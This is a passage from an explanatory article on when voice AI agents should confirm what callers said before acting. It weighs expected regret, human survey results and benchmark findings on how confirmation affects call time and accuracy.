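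That last finding is harder to apply to a voice agent. Carrying on smoothly works if the next exchange will expose a mistake, as it does when a traveller can't find the building the guide has just mentioned, but nothing comparable exposes a mistake in a parcel order. The guides were also people and good at spotting nonsense, which the models in *Pardon?* mostly were not. And 16 participants are too few to settle how callers in general would react.

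### Would constant checking make agents tiresome?

Confirming every word would slow the call, and Ray and Barres note that confirming every detail can frustrate callers. It is useful to compare the delay and irritation a question would cause with the harm likely to result from not asking it.

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, describe this comparison with *expected regret*, the amount someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. When there is one likely reading and acting on a wrong one has a fixed cost, it comes to

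expected regret = chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the caller gave the street number as "fifteen", and asking to confirm takes ten seconds. If sending a parcel to the wrong house would waste half an hour of the caller's time, the expected regret of going ahead without asking is 0.1 × 1,800 seconds, or three minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent is only looking up delivery times for that street number, and a wrong lookup would waste five seconds, the expected regret is half a second, so it should go ahead.

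People behave roughly this way. In one of the experiments, 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask a question before following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets or breaking down one of several doors. Having more than one option raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100. Raising the stakes of a mistake added only about 4 points, so stakes mattered less than the theory might suggest. Adding a third option did not change the rating further, but it made people less willing to act at once.

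EVA-Bench judges agents by a similar rule. Under the instructions that Bogavelli and colleagues give its judge, an agent should clear up any ambiguity before making a change it can't reverse, but needn't do so before a simple lookup unless the lookup fails. An agent that follows this rule avoids most questions and asks the rest when a mistake would be serious. A lookup that opens a customer's account deserves more care than the rule implies, because a misheard name could open someone else's account.

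In τ-Elicitation, the protocol added about 25 seconds to a call across all systems and raised success on ordinary calls by about 25 percentage points. For every 100 calls, that is about 2,500 extra seconds for 25 more correct values, or roughly 100 seconds for each. Most of the calls that Ray and Barres timed lasted less than two minutes. If a wrong value leads to even one more phone call, the protocol saves callers roughly as much time as it adds. This comparison leaves out the harm from a wrong delivery or the wrong medicine.

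An agent that checked only doubtful values would be even quicker, but it would have to identify them correctly. When GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini could choose which values to check, they left about a third of their wrong values unchecked. Until agents get better at this, the safer design is to confirm every key entity before an irreversible step and to run searches without confirmation. The agent can save time by confirming several details in one sentence, and it can read 15 as "one five" so that nobody mistakes it for fifty.

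The simulated callers in τ-Elicitation never lost patience, so the time calculation leaves out people who hang up. It also leaves out how callers feel when a check fails. A caller may not mind spelling a surname once, but most of the wrong values these agents checked were still wrong afterwards. A caller who spells a name correctly and still gets the wrong account has also lost the 25 seconds.
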